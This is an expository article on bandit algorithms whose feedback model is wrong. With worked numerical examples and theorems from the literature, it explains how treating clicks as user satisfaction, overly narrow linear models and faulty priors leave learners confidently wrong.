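# Overconfident estimates in bandit learning when the model of user feedback is wrong

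## What a bandit learner observes and what it assumes

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how well it did, but never finds out how the others would have done in its place. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to medical trials that ignored incoming evidence about the drug when allocating patients. Large technology companies now use bandit algorithms to recommend news, set prices and place advertisements.

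A bandit learner on a website rarely observes what its designers want to improve. It observes clicks, and the designers have to decide what a click means. If they decide wrongly, the learner can collect millions of clicks, narrow the uncertainty in its estimates to a fraction of a percentage point, and still be wrong about what people value. Whether this happens, and how much it harms users, depends on how the algorithm turns responses into estimates and which of its assumptions fails.

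### One article per visit

The usual example is a news site, which Slivkins (2019) uses to open *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. A visitor arrives, the site shows one article, and the visitor clicks or does not. Each article is an arm, and the learner receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The basic version has K arms and T rounds. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know, and each display of the arm draws a reward independently from it. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models Yahoo's front page in this way, with an article's expected reward equal to its click rate.

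Since the learner sees a response only to the article it showed, it faces a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means showing the article that looks best so far. Exploration means showing one that looks worse, or that few people have seen, in order to learn more about it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a learner that only exploits. Suppose three articles have true click rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. It happens to show the third article first and gets a click on both of the first two displays. That article's estimate rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so the learner keeps showing it. The estimate settles at the true rate of 0.7, but the learner never shows the first article and so never learns that its click rate is 0.9.

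Regret is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm, minus the expected total reward from the learner's own choices. The learner stuck on the third article loses 0.2 clicks per visit, so its regret grows linearly with the number of visits. A good learner has sublinear regret, which means its average loss per visit shrinks towards zero.

Regret is measured in the same unit as the reward, so when the reward is a click, regret counts missed clicks. The users' own loss is in satisfaction, which the site wants the learner to maximise. For a single article, one can express satisfaction as the probability that displaying it leads to a click the reader is glad of. Regret in clicks and regret in satisfaction agree only if the same articles rank highest on both measures. A learner that sees only clicks can drive its regret in clicks towards zero while its regret in satisfaction keeps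 growing.

### From observations to choices

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule deals with the trade-off by adding a bonus for lack of data. For each article the learner keeps the number of displays, n, and the share of those displays that led to a click. At visit t it computes

index = click share + 2√(ln t / n)

and shows the article with the highest index. This is the form in *Multi-armed bandits and beyond*; Li and colleagues use a bonus of α/√n, with a constant α that the operator sets.

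Suppose a site with two articles has had 10,000 visits. It has shown the first article 7,500 times, with clicks on 10% of displays, and the second 2,500 times, with clicks on 5%. The bonuses are 0.070 and 0.121, so the indices are 0.170 and 0.171. The next visitor therefore sees the second article, even though its click share is half as high. If that share holds, about fifty more displays will lower its bonus enough for the first article to be shown again. Over a long run, the weaker article gets a shrinking fraction of the visits, and regret grows only logarithmically with the number of visits.

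Li and colleagues introduced the LinUCB algorithm for sites that have some information about their visitors. It describes each visitor by a list of numbers, the features x, and assumes that an article's expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with a separate set of unknown weights for each article. Yahoo used six features. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five clusters of readers, and the sixth was a constant.

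1. For each article the learner holds a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. It computes the weights θ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero.
2. It computes the index xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), the predicted click rate for this visitor plus a bonus.
3. It shows the article with the highest index and records the reward r.
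4. For that article only, it adds xxᵀ to A and r·x to b.

If the constant is the only feature, A is n + 1, where n is the number of displays, and the bonus becomes α/√(n + 1), which is almost the plain UCB bonus. With more features, the bonus is large when the article has been shown to few visitors like the current one. On a week of recorded Yahoo traffic (about 36 million events), LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of a simple rule that ignored the features and explored at random.

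Thompson sampling chooses articles using random draws instead of a bonus. The learner represents its beliefs about each article's click rate with a beta distribution, a two-parameter curve over the values from 0 to 1. Both parameters start at 1, so the curve is flat and every click rate is treated as equally plausible. A click adds one to the first parameter, and a display without a click adds one to the second. At each visit, the learner draws a click rate at random from each article's curve and shows the article with the highest draw.

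Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best of the three, given the learner's current beliefs. These probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The learner therefore practically never picks the second option, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but picks the third fairly often because it has hardly any data on that option.

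None of the three rules has a term for the possibility that its model is wrong, so the stated uncertainty depends on how much data the learner has and very little on whether the model fits those data. The UCB bonus contains only t and n. In LinUCB, the matrix A records the features of visitors who saw an article but not their clicks, so the bonus shrinks just as fast when the linear model predicts badly as when it predicts well. A beta curve narrows as displays accumulate, whatever the mix of responses.

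### What a 95% interval promises

The bonus in a UCB rule is half the width of a confidence interval. For LinUCB, Li and colleagues show that the predicted and true expected rewards differ by at most the bonus, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2). For a 95% interval, δ is 0.05 and α is about 2.36. The result requires the expected reward to be linear in the features and the clicks to be independent of one another given the features. The second requirement is hard to meet in an actual run, because earlier clicks determine which later visits enter an article's record.

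Coverage is how often an interval would contain the true value if we collected the data many times. If the model's assumptions hold, about 95 in every 100 95% confidence intervals would contain it. A Bayesian learner's 95% interval instead contains 95% of the learner's current belief about the value. It has 95% coverage on average only if the prior (the belief the learner started with) and the model of the noise are right.

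*Effects of Model Misspecification on Bayesian Bandits* (Sweeney, van Adelsberg and colleagues, 2020) checks coverage by counting the days on which the observed response rate falls inside the model's interval for that day. With 90% intervals and ten days, about nine of the daily rates should fall inside, though seven, eight or ten would not be worrying over so few days.

Operators do not always use the α that the theory calls for. Li and colleagues say that this value may be larger than necessary, and they chose theirs by comparing the click rates of several values on one day of traffic. This is reasonable engineering, but an interval tuned this way only guides exploration and no longer has a stated coverage.

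The "true value" here is the expected reward as the site records it. An interval with perfect coverage of an article's click rate guarantees nothing about how many readers were glad they clicked.

### Why the reward is a click

Designers know that clicks are a rough measure. Lattimore and Szepesvári write that "the real objective is rarely just to maximise clicks", and mention other goals including user satisfaction, diversity, freshness and fairness. Li and colleagues describe the aim of a personalised site as satisfying users in the long run, but they then define the payoff as 1 for a click, which makes the number of clicks the goal.

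Bandit learners use clicks mostly because they are plentiful. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* that explicit feedback such as ratings is rare, so recommender systems rely on implicit signals such as clicks and time spent on a page. Speed also matters because the available content can change quickly. Yahoo's editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour, so a learner there needed feedback while an article was still on offer. Clicks came in immediately and in bulk. The slice of Yahoo's traffic that received random articles produced about 4.7 million events in a single day, each recording whether the user clicked.

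A proxy reward is a quickly observed signal that stands in for the outcome that matters. The bandit framework accepts any number as a reward, and Slivkins's list of applications includes both proxies and outcomes that matter. The reward is the number of clicks for content and "1 if the user is satisfied" for web search, but a server log records only the clicks.

### Three errors under one name

Researchers use the word "misspecification" for three different failures, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

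Feedback is misspecified when the observed signal does not measure satisfaction in the way the learner assumes. For example, a headline may hold back the one fact the reader wants. Many people click, find a thin article and leave annoyed, but the learner records each click as a success. These readers clicked because of the item's appeal, which is whatever makes a user click on it apart from the satisfaction it gives. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study of online news reading in which users clicked on articles that they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In *LOLA* (2024), a paper on choosing among headlines with a bandit algorithm and a language model, the arms are different headlines for the same article and the reward is the click. Headline tests like this are an especially clear case because the article is the same whichever headline wins, so they rank headlines largely by appeal.

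The general description of Thompson sampling by Russo and colleagues shows where this error enters. The learner observes an outcome y and receives a reward r(y), where r is a known function. The learner is uncertain how often each article produces each outcome, and it updates that belief with every visit. It treats r as certain, so no amount of data can change r. The learner's feedback model is its assumption about how a response depends on what the user values. In the standard set-up, the designer fixes this model before the first visitor arrives.

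Function misspecification occurs when the signal is right but no model in the learner's class gives the true average reward of every arm. Suppose every click on the news site means a satisfied reader, and the site runs LinUCB with the visitor's age as a feature. An article on student loans attracts 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds whose children are applying to university, but hardly anyone in between. LinUCB fits a straight line in age, which cannot have two peaks, so its predictions will be too low for some ages and too high for others, whatever weights it learns.

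The remaining error lies in the prior or the noise model. A site that starts with a flat prior treats a 60% click rate as just as plausible as a 1% rate, even if none of its past articles has passed 5%. Russo and colleagues simulated this mistake with three advertisements whose true click rates were mostly around 1% or 2%, and found that the flat prior slowed learning and raised regret. The noise model can be wrong when, for example, a big political story breaks and everyone who visits that day is unusually keen on politics. A learner that counts the day's 20,000 visitors as 20,000 independent draws will compute intervals that are far too narrow, because it has in effect observed one unusual day. Sweeney and colleagues call this overdispersion, meaning that the data vary more than the model can represent. They find that it makes the learner overconfident, so that it explores too little and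 favours arms that had a lucky start.

More data corrects some of these errors but not others. The influence of a poor prior fades as clicks accumulate, provided the prior did not rule out the truth. According to Sweeney and colleagues, the bias from overdispersion also eventually disappears if click rates are stable, though slowly, and it may be permanent if they drift. More clicks do not fix a class of models that is too narrow, but a site can detect the problem by comparing predicted with actual clicks in each age group. That comparison does not reveal feedback misspecification, because the model may still predict clicks accurately for every article and every group of readers, and its intervals may cover the click rates as often as they should. To find the error, the site would need other evidence of what its readers thought of the articles, and it used clicks because such evidence was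 scarce.

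## How treating clicks as satisfaction produces confident wrong estimates

Let c be an article's click rate, and let q be the share of its clicks that satisfy the reader. The article's satisfaction rate per display is then c × q. Counting every click as a success amounts to setting q = 1 for every article, so the learner's estimate settles at c, which is too high by c(1 − q). The error is largest for articles that many people click on and few of them enjoy.

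Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, model a platform whose utility can take the same form, the click rate c multiplied by q, the average value of the item once a user has opened it. Each vendor wants as many clicks as possible and sets the click rate by choosing how to describe the item, while the item's value stays fixed. Vendors write their own titles and descriptions on YouTube, Airbnb and Amazon, so they can raise c by exaggerating and have little direct reason to care about q.

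### An example with two articles

Suppose a site has two articles. Article A has a teasing headline but little substance, and article B is solid but has a dull headline.

| Article | Click rate c | Share of glad clicks q | Satisfaction cq | Learner's long-run estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | +0.24 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.15 | +0.03 |

B gives twice as much satisfaction per display as A, but the learner's estimate for A is twice its estimate for B.

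We can calculate how quickly the learner becomes confident of this with a Hoeffding interval, a standard confidence interval for the average of independent values between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, its half-width after n displays is √(ln 40 / (2n)), or about 1.36/√n. If the interval is centred on A's click rate of 0.30, A's true satisfaction of 0.06 falls outside it after about 33 displays. In an actual run, the click share varies around 0.30, so this number would vary a little. After 10,000 displays, the half-width is about 0.014 and the interval is 0.286 to 0.314, but the error is still 0.24, roughly 18 times the half-width. B's error is much smaller, so its true value falls outside the interval only after about 2,050 displays.

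The interval still covers the click rate. Unmodelled noise and selective display can cause an interval to miss the click rate, but neither is present here. However, the interval's coverage of satisfaction gets worse with more data.

If the learner chooses between the articles with the UCB index used earlier, the click share plus 2√(ln t / n), it keeps showing B until B's bonus is too small to make up for the lower click share. Setting the two indices equal gives an estimate of roughly 2,200 showings of B in a million visits, with A shown the rest of the time. The learner's regret is about 330 clicks, against the 300,000 or so that it collects, so its performance is almost perfect when measured by clicks. But it loses 0.06 in satisfaction on nearly every visit, or almost 60,000 glad clicks in total. A site that tossed a coin for each visitor would have lost 30,000. Learning doubles the harm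 in this example because the learner uses the click data to show the worse article more often.

### How estimates become extreme

An estimated click rate cannot exceed 1, which limits how wrong it can be. Many learners instead give each item a score on an open-ended scale and convert it to a click probability with a logistic curve. The score is the log-odds of a click, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a click to the chance of no click. A score of 0 means a 50% click rate.

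Let u be how much a user values an item, with 0 for indifference and negative numbers for dislike. This u is a score and not a probability like cq. Suppose the true log-odds of a click are βu + b, where b is the item's appeal and β measures how strongly clicks respond to value. The learner leaves out appeal and assumes that the log-odds are β′u. With enough data it matches the observed click rate exactly, so β′ times its estimate equals βu + b, and the estimate is

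(βu + b) / β′.

Suppose users mildly dislike an item (u = −0.5), but it has strong appeal (b = 2). With β = 1 and β′ = 0.5, the true log-odds of a click are 1.5, so users click on about 82% of displays. The learner's estimate of u is 1.5/0.5 = 3. After 10,000 displays, the usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 2.9 to 3.1, which excludes the true value of −0.5.

Leaving out appeal gives the estimate the wrong sign, and the wrong slope then magnifies it. Even with the correct slope, β′ = 1, the estimate would be +1.5. A learner with β′ = 0.5 models clicks as depending only weakly on value, so only a very high value can account for an 82% click rate. With β′ = 0.25 the estimate would be +6, and it grows without limit as β′ approaches zero. A wrong slope alone is less harmful. If the item had no appeal, the learner with β′ = 0.5 would estimate its value at −1, which exaggerates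 the dislike but has the right sign.

Appeal can also make the learner rank an item that users dislike above one that they like. An item that users like (u = 1) but that has an off-putting title (b = −1) gets clicks on half its displays, so the learner scores it at 0, three points below the disliked item.

### Errors about articles the site has never shown

A site with thousands of new articles cannot learn about each one from scratch. It can describe articles by features and fit one set of weights for all of them. What it learns from old articles then applies to new ones, and so does any error in the weights.

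Suppose the site rates each article from 0 to 1 on depth and on sensationalism, and that the true relationships are

click rate = 0.15 + 0.10 × depth + 0.25 × sensationalism

satisfaction = 0.10 + 0.10 × depth − 0.08 × sensationalism.

Sensational headlines bring in clicks and disappoint readers. The site has shown three articles 10,000 times each and is considering two new ones.

| Article | Depth | Sensationalism | Click rate | Satisfaction |
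|---|---|---|---|---|
| News brief | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Investigation | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gossip item | 0 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.06 |
| New tabloid story | 0 | 1 | 0.40 (predicted) | 0.02 |
| New long read | 0.8 | 0 | 0.23 (predicted) | 0.18 |

A learner that fits a linear model to the clicks finds the weights in the first equation, with a little noise. If it uses them as weights for satisfaction, the weight on depth is right, but the weight on sensationalism has the wrong sign (+0.25 instead of −0.08). It then predicts satisfaction of 0.40 for the tabloid story and 0.23 for the long read, although the long read would give nine times as much satisfaction.

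The learner also gives this prediction a narrow 95% interval, about 0.40 ± 0.02. In the fitted model, the tabloid story's click rate is twice the gossip item's rate minus the news brief's rate, and the learner has estimated both of those rates precisely. In the two-article example, the learner needed 33 displays of A to become confidently wrong about it, but here it makes the same kind of error about an article that nobody has seen. LinUCB's bonus for the story would also be small, because it depends on whether a new item's features resemble combinations of features already in the learner's data.

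### Why exploration and monitoring miss the error

Exploration reduces errors caused by too little data. The gap between A's click share and its satisfaction combines sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n, with a bias of c(1 − q) = 0.24, which does not depend on n. The bonus in a UCB rule covers only the noise. Even if the site forced the learner to show both articles equally often forever, its estimates would converge to the true click rates, 0.30 and 0.15, and it would still rank A higher.

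Widening the intervals to account for uncertainty about q does not help either. If the learner knows only that q lies between 0 and 1, it can infer from clicks only that satisfaction lies between 0 and c. The interval is then 0 to 0.30 for A and 0 to 0.15 for B. Both intervals contain the true value, but further displays do not narrow them, so a rule that picks the highest upper bound still picks A every time.

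Checking predictions against clicks would not reveal the error, because the learner predicts that 30% of visitors will click on A, and 30% do. A controlled experiment comparing the trained learner with a coin toss between the two articles would be even more misleading. It would show clicks rising by a third, from 22.5% of displays with the coin toss to about 30% with the learner, but it would not measure satisfaction, which would fall by a third, from 0.09 to 0.06.

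Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, find a similar problem with time spent on a platform. In their model, a platform tries to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. Some items trigger an impulse to continue to the next item without thinking. After other items, the user considers whether to continue. Sessions get longer when the content stays worthwhile for longer, which is good for the user, but also when more items trigger the impulse, which can leave the user worse off. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases from session length alone, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that doing so is difficult even with detailed behavioural data and controlled experiments. In some versions of the model, the platform eventually gets a warning when users, who can foresee how their visits will go, stop coming at all after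 a series of changes that each raised engagement.

### Two worlds with the same clicks

A short proof shows that no algorithm can detect the problem from clicks alone without further information about how clicks relate to satisfaction.

Imagine two possible worlds. In both, users click on A with probability 0.30 and on B with probability 0.15, independently at each visit, and users are glad of 80% of their clicks on B. The worlds differ only in A's share of glad clicks:

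- In the clickbait world, A's share is 0.2. A's satisfaction is 0.06 and B's is 0.12, so B is better by 0.06.
- In the honest world, A's share is 0.6. A's satisfaction is 0.18 and B's is 0.12, so A is better by 0.06.

Let N be the expected number of times a learner shows A in T visits to the clickbait world. The learner's choices depend only on past clicks and its own random draws, and clicks follow the same distribution in both worlds, so it also shows A an expected N times in the honest world. Each display of A adds 0.06 to the regret in the clickbait world, for a total of 0.06N. Each display of B adds 0.06 in the honest world, for a total of 0.06(T − N). These regrets sum to 0.06T, so at least one is 0.03T or more. More generally, if the gap is Δ in both worlds, any learner's regret is at least ΔT/2 in one of them.

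The argument applies to every algorithm, however much data or computing power it has. The click-maximising learner does very well in the honest world but loses almost the full ΔT in the clickbait world. Choosing by coin toss loses exactly ΔT/2 in each world, and no learner can do better than that in the worst case.

A Bayesian learner that assigns some probability to both worlds would remain uncertain about which one is true. If it starts by giving each world a probability of one half, the probabilities are still one half each after a million visits, because every sequence of clicks is equally likely in the two worlds. The overconfidence in the two-article example comes from the designer's choice to treat q = 1 as certain. The learner's data provided no evidence for or against that choice.

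Researchers on partial monitoring, a general theory of learners that see some feedback but not their own losses, have worked out when this happens. Learning is possible under global observability, which *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) defines as being able to compute the difference in losses between any two actions from the feedback, using the feedback of other actions if necessary. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) sorts problems with finitely many actions into four classes, in which the best achievable worst-case regret over n rounds is zero, grows roughly like √n, grows roughly like n^(2/3), or grows linearly. Problems in the last class are known as "hopeless". The smallest example, in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), has two actions, one with a loss of 1 and the other with no loss, and a signal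 that is always the same. The problem with articles A and B is also hopeless, even though one gets twice as many clicks as the other, because the clicks don't depend on whether readers were glad.

*The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) uses a similar pair of worlds to study a learner with a limited budget for observing true outcomes. After each action, the learner also gets a signal that doesn't use the budget and equals 1 with probability p whichever action it took. If the signal is 0, the true outcome is the same for both actions. If the signal is 1, the true outcome reveals which action is better. The average difference between the actions is p. A learner that has a budget of m outcomes and must decide whether to observe each one before seeing the signal has a worst-case regret of at least (pT/2)(1 − pm) when pm is below 1. As m goes to zero, this becomes pT/2, the same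 bound as for clicks. A learner that sees the signal first can wait for the first 1, observe that outcome, and choose correctly from then on, with an expected regret of at most 1/2. The signal tells the learner when the true outcome is informative, but never which action is better. One observation is enough because the informative outcomes contain no noise.

The two-world proof assumes that the learner has no ratings, surveys or other evidence, and no prior reason to favour one world, so it does not show that satisfaction is unknowable. Maghakian and colleagues cite a similar general result that a learner that never sees its reward needs some assumption connecting the reward to the feedback. Methods for learning q therefore need either such an assumption or outside evidence.

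### When wrong estimates still give the right choice

An estimate of an arm's value can be wrong (a level error) without changing which arm looks best. If the learner only picks the arm that looks best, an error causes regret only when it makes the wrong arm look best (a ranking error).

Let q be the share of an article's clicks that readers were glad of. If A has the higher click rate, a learner that treats clicks as satisfaction ranks A and B wrongly exactly when B's q divided by A's q exceeds A's click rate divided by B's. In the two-article example, the ratio of q is 4 and the ratio of click rates is 2, so the learner ranks them wrongly. The ranking would have been right if readers had been glad of more than 40% of their clicks on A. If q is the same for every article, clicks always give the right ranking. With q = 0.2 for both articles, satisfaction is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B, so the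 learner overestimates both by a factor of five but still correctly shows A.

In *Cascading Bandits* (2015), Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues simulated a user who reads down a list of four items chosen from sixteen. Each item has some probability of attracting a click, and each click has some probability of satisfying the user. The learner sees only the clicks and treats the last one as a sign that the user was satisfied. They point out that this learner is not guaranteed to succeed, because not every click satisfies. The satisfaction probability was the same for all items, either 1 or 0.7, and regret levelled off within 100,000 rounds in every setting. Their informal explanation is that the learner does not need exact values to do well. The result is encouraging for sites where the satisfaction probability varies little between items, but the simulations did not test clickbait, which arises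 only when that probability differs between items.

Function misspecification can produce harmless level errors too. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two arms whose true rewards are 20 and 18. The learner assumes that the first arm is worth three times as much as the second, with rewards of 3θ and θ for some unknown θ. No θ comes within 8.5 of both true rewards, although they are only 2 apart. Depending on how often the learner has tried each arm, its estimate of θ lies anywhere between 6.7 and 18, so its estimate for the first arm can be as high as 54. It still correctly picks the first arm every time. Banerjee and Gopalan describe a region of such cases, in which the best arm has the highest estimate whatever mix of arms the learner has tried, and prove that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T throughout it. The protection depends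 on the true rewards being in the order the model assumes. If the first arm were worth 18 and the second 20, the same learner would pick the first arm forever and lose 2 per round.

An error in the level of an estimate can also cause a ranking error when the site compares that estimate with a properly measured one. Suppose q is 0.2 for both articles, and the site could instead show an editor's choice, whose satisfaction a survey measured at 0.10. The learner estimates A's satisfaction at 0.30 and rejects the editor's choice, although A's actual satisfaction is only 0.06.

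Treating a missing click as a rejection can also make estimates too low, because users may never see the lower items on a page. In the cascade model of Kveton and colleagues, users read from the top and stop at the first item that attracts them. If each item attracts 20% of the users who see it, only 51% of users reach the fourth item (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and about 10% of all users click it. A learner that counts every display without a click as a rejection would estimate the item's attraction at half its true value. Kveton and colleagues avoid this by updating estimates only for the clicked item and those above it. This correction works if users do read that way. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) notes that the guarantees for such methods no longer hold if users follow a different click model.

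Users may also like an article without clicking on it. The product cq leaves this out because it counts only clicks, so it can never exceed the click rate. *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback* (2020) models errors in both directions, with one rate for clicks on things the user does not like and another for missing clicks on things the user likes. If these rates are 10% and 30%, an article that 80% of users like gets clicks from 58% of them, and one that 5% like gets clicks from 13%. The learner underestimates the good article and overestimates the bad one, but it ranks them correctly. Clickbait breaks the ranking because some articles get mistaken clicks at a much higher rate than others.

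Clicks can be useful alongside true outcomes even when they rank the arms backwards. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) describes a synthetic test in which the average proxy values ranked the arms in exactly the reverse order of the true rewards. The algorithm observed both and used the proxy only to account for some of the random variation in the rewards. When the correlation between proxy and reward within an arm reached about 0.4, the algorithm needed fewer observations than without the proxy. At zero correlation, the proxy slowed it down.

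A correct ranking may not be enough when vendors react to the learner. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a platform that values clicks on good items but also wants each item's click rate to match its quality. They suppose that the platform knows every item's post-click value exactly and always shows the best item. That item's vendor cannot lose its place, so it exaggerates until everybody clicks. In one example, the best item has a value of 0.8 and the platform wants it to have a click rate of 0.88. When the click rate is 1 instead, the platform's utility per visit falls from about 0.67 to 0.60, so its regret grows linearly even though it has picked the right item.

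### Utility lost when users choose rationally

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that a platform can lose a great deal of utility even if its users never fall for clickbait or scroll impulsively, and always choose what is best for them.

At each visit in the model, the platform shows a user two items, and the user picks one or leaves. Each option has a base value plus a random element that varies by visit, and the user picks the option with the highest total. Items are either popular or niche. Popular items have the same positive base value for everyone, and leaving has a base value of 0. Niche items have a base value of −1 for most users, but (1 − f)/f for a small fraction f of users, called fans, which makes the average over all users zero. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item's base value is 99 for each of them. Engagement is the number of visits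 on which the user picks an item, and utility is the total value of what users pick, including when they leave.

Besbes and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if f is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing everyone two popular items at every visit, so it never finds out who the fans are. With a base value of 1 for popular items, users pick something on about 84% of visits. Showing one popular and one niche item lowers this to about 76% for users who are not fans. Finding a fan would raise that person's engagement from 84% to almost 100%, but fans are so rare that this gain does not make up for the engagement lost while searching for them.

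The search raises average utility by about 1 per visit, from about 1.86 without it. This gain stays about the same however rare the fans are, because a fraction f of users are fans and each gains about 1/f per visit. Engagement reflects little of this gain because it has a ceiling, with a delighted user and a mildly pleased user both counting as one pick.

To measure the loss, Besbes and colleagues compare the engagement-maximising policy with a simple alternative that first shows each user one item of each type, then switches to popular items once the user's choices suggest they are not a fan. When fans are very rare, one visit is usually enough to prompt the switch, because other users pick the niche item only about 9% of the time. Searching therefore makes mainly the first visit worse, which matters less the more weight the platform gives to future visits. This weight is called the discount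 factor, where 0 means that only the current visit counts and values close to 1 mean that later visits count almost as much.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform could thus raise utility by more than half while losing almost no engagement, but a platform that maximises engagement would not do so. In this part of the paper, Besbes and colleagues assume that the platform knows the values of both types of item and the share of fans, so it loses utility because it maximises engagement, not because it has false beliefs. Better estimates of engagement would therefore not recover the lost utility.

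The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that each fan values niche items more as fans become rarer, without limit, which keeps the average gain at 1. If a fan's enjoyment had a fixed ceiling, the gain would shrink along with the number of fans. Besbes and colleagues relax some of their assumptions in simulations, where the values of niche items follow a range of smoother distributions and the platform knows none of the values in advance. There the alternative policy shows both types for a set number of visits, then shows only the type that the user picked more often. When few users place a positive value on niche items and the platform is patient, this policy again gains a lot of utility for a very small loss of engagement.

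Both alternative policies estimate utility from users' choices instead of measuring it. They can do this because users in the model see the two types side by side and pick the one they value more. This assumption provides the link between behaviour and value that is missing from the two worlds with identical clicks. It would fail for users who pick the item with the more exciting title. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences, changing tastes and boredom with repeated content to future work.

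## Worst-case theorems on misspecified linear bandits

Even if every click comes from a satisfied reader, a learner can make mistakes because its class of models is too narrow. Theorists have worked out how much this function misspecification can hurt its performance, mostly for linear models.

In a misspecified linear bandit, every arm has a list of d features, x, and

average reward = x·θ + deviation.

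Here θ is a list of unknown weights shared by all arms, and x·θ is the sum of an arm's features, each multiplied by its weight. The deviation can differ from arm to arm but always lies between −ε and ε. The learner knows the features, and when it picks an arm it observes x·θ plus that arm's deviation and random noise.

If ε is zero, good linear algorithms have regret of order d√T, however many arms there are. An ordinary UCB rule learns about each of N arms separately and has regret of order √(NT). With ten features and 10,000 articles, the UCB rate is ten times the linear one, so a site has good reason to use a linear model even if nobody believes it is exactly right.

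### One arm that breaks the pattern

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every exactly linear problem must have regret that grows linearly in T on some problem where a single arm deviates from the linear model.

The proof relies on the fact that an efficient linear learner rarely tries most of the arms. Suppose a site has 1,001 articles. Readers click on the best one 50% of the time and on each of the others 40% of the time, and a linear model fits these rates exactly. Suppose also that a learner's expected regret is at most 500 clicks over a million visits. The learner loses 0.1 clicks on average each time it shows a weaker article, so it shows weaker articles at most 5,000 times in expectation. There are 1,000 of them, so at least one is shown five times or fewer in expectation.

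Now suppose this neglected article has a true click rate of 60%, the highest on the site. The learner can only find this out by showing the article, and five displays are not enough to tell 60% from 40%. Even five displays without a click would be only about eight times less likely at 60% than at 40%. There is therefore some chance that the learner keeps showing the same article as before on nearly every visit and loses 0.1 clicks each time. In the general proof, the number of arms grows like √T, so the neglected arm's expected number of displays stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs.

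The theorem is weaker in practice than "linear regret" suggests. The chance of overlooking the arm does not depend on T, but the proof's lower bound on that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of displays allowed, so the chance could be tiny. The proof also requires about √T arms, which is 1,000 for a site with a million visits. A site with that many visits and only 50 articles could show every article thousands of times.

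Two arms are enough, however, to make a particular algorithm fail, as Ghosh and colleagues show for OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB. The learner in the earlier example, which assumes the first arm is worth three times as much as the second when the true rewards are 18 and 20, fails in the same way. Because its model fixes the ratio between the two rewards, data on the first arm also reduce its uncertainty about the second.

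### Testing for linearity first

Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking the linear model before relying on it. Their algorithm, Robust Linear Bandit, tries d + 1 arms k times each. It fits a linear model to the first d arms, predicts the last arm's reward, and compares the interval around this prediction with an interval based on that arm's own rewards. If the intervals overlap, the algorithm runs OFUL from then on. If they don't, it drops the features and runs ordinary UCB.

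The test works well if most arms deviate, for example because of errors in measuring the features, but it rarely detects a single deviating arm. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, the algorithm samples 21 arms, so it has a 2.1% chance of including the deviating one.

The test also needs enough data. Ghosh and colleagues tried the algorithm on a Yahoo dataset with ratings from 0 to 4, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. With 70 trials per arm, the algorithm detected the misspecification and switched to UCB after 3,570 rounds of testing. With ten trials per arm, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and the algorithm chose OFUL and had high regret.

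This dataset also gives some idea of how large deviations are in practice. The linear fit had an average error of 0.15 and a maximum error of 0.67, compared with an average rating of 1.13. These errors are substantial, but one dataset is not enough to establish what is typical.

### How small errors add up

A deviation of at most ε on each arm can produce a much larger prediction error, because the learner combines the rewards of many arms. Suppose a news site uses 25 features, one for each topic. Each of 25 articles covers a single topic, with a 1 for that topic and 0 for the rest. A digest covers all the topics, with 0.2 for each. The linear part of the click rate is 0.02 for each one-topic article, so it is 25 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.10 for the digest. The true click rates are 0.07 for each one-topic article and 0.05 for the digest, so each differs from its linear part by 0.05. No other weights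 would make the largest deviation smaller, so the misspecification level is 0.05.

The site has shown each one-topic article 10,000 times and has never shown the digest. The learner estimates the digest's click rate as 0.2 times the sum of the 25 articles' click rates, which gives 0.35, seven times the true rate. The articles' deviations from the linear model contribute 25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the error, and the digest's own deviation adds 0.05. With α = 2.36, LinUCB's bonus for the digest is only 0.024, far too small to cover the total error of 0.30.

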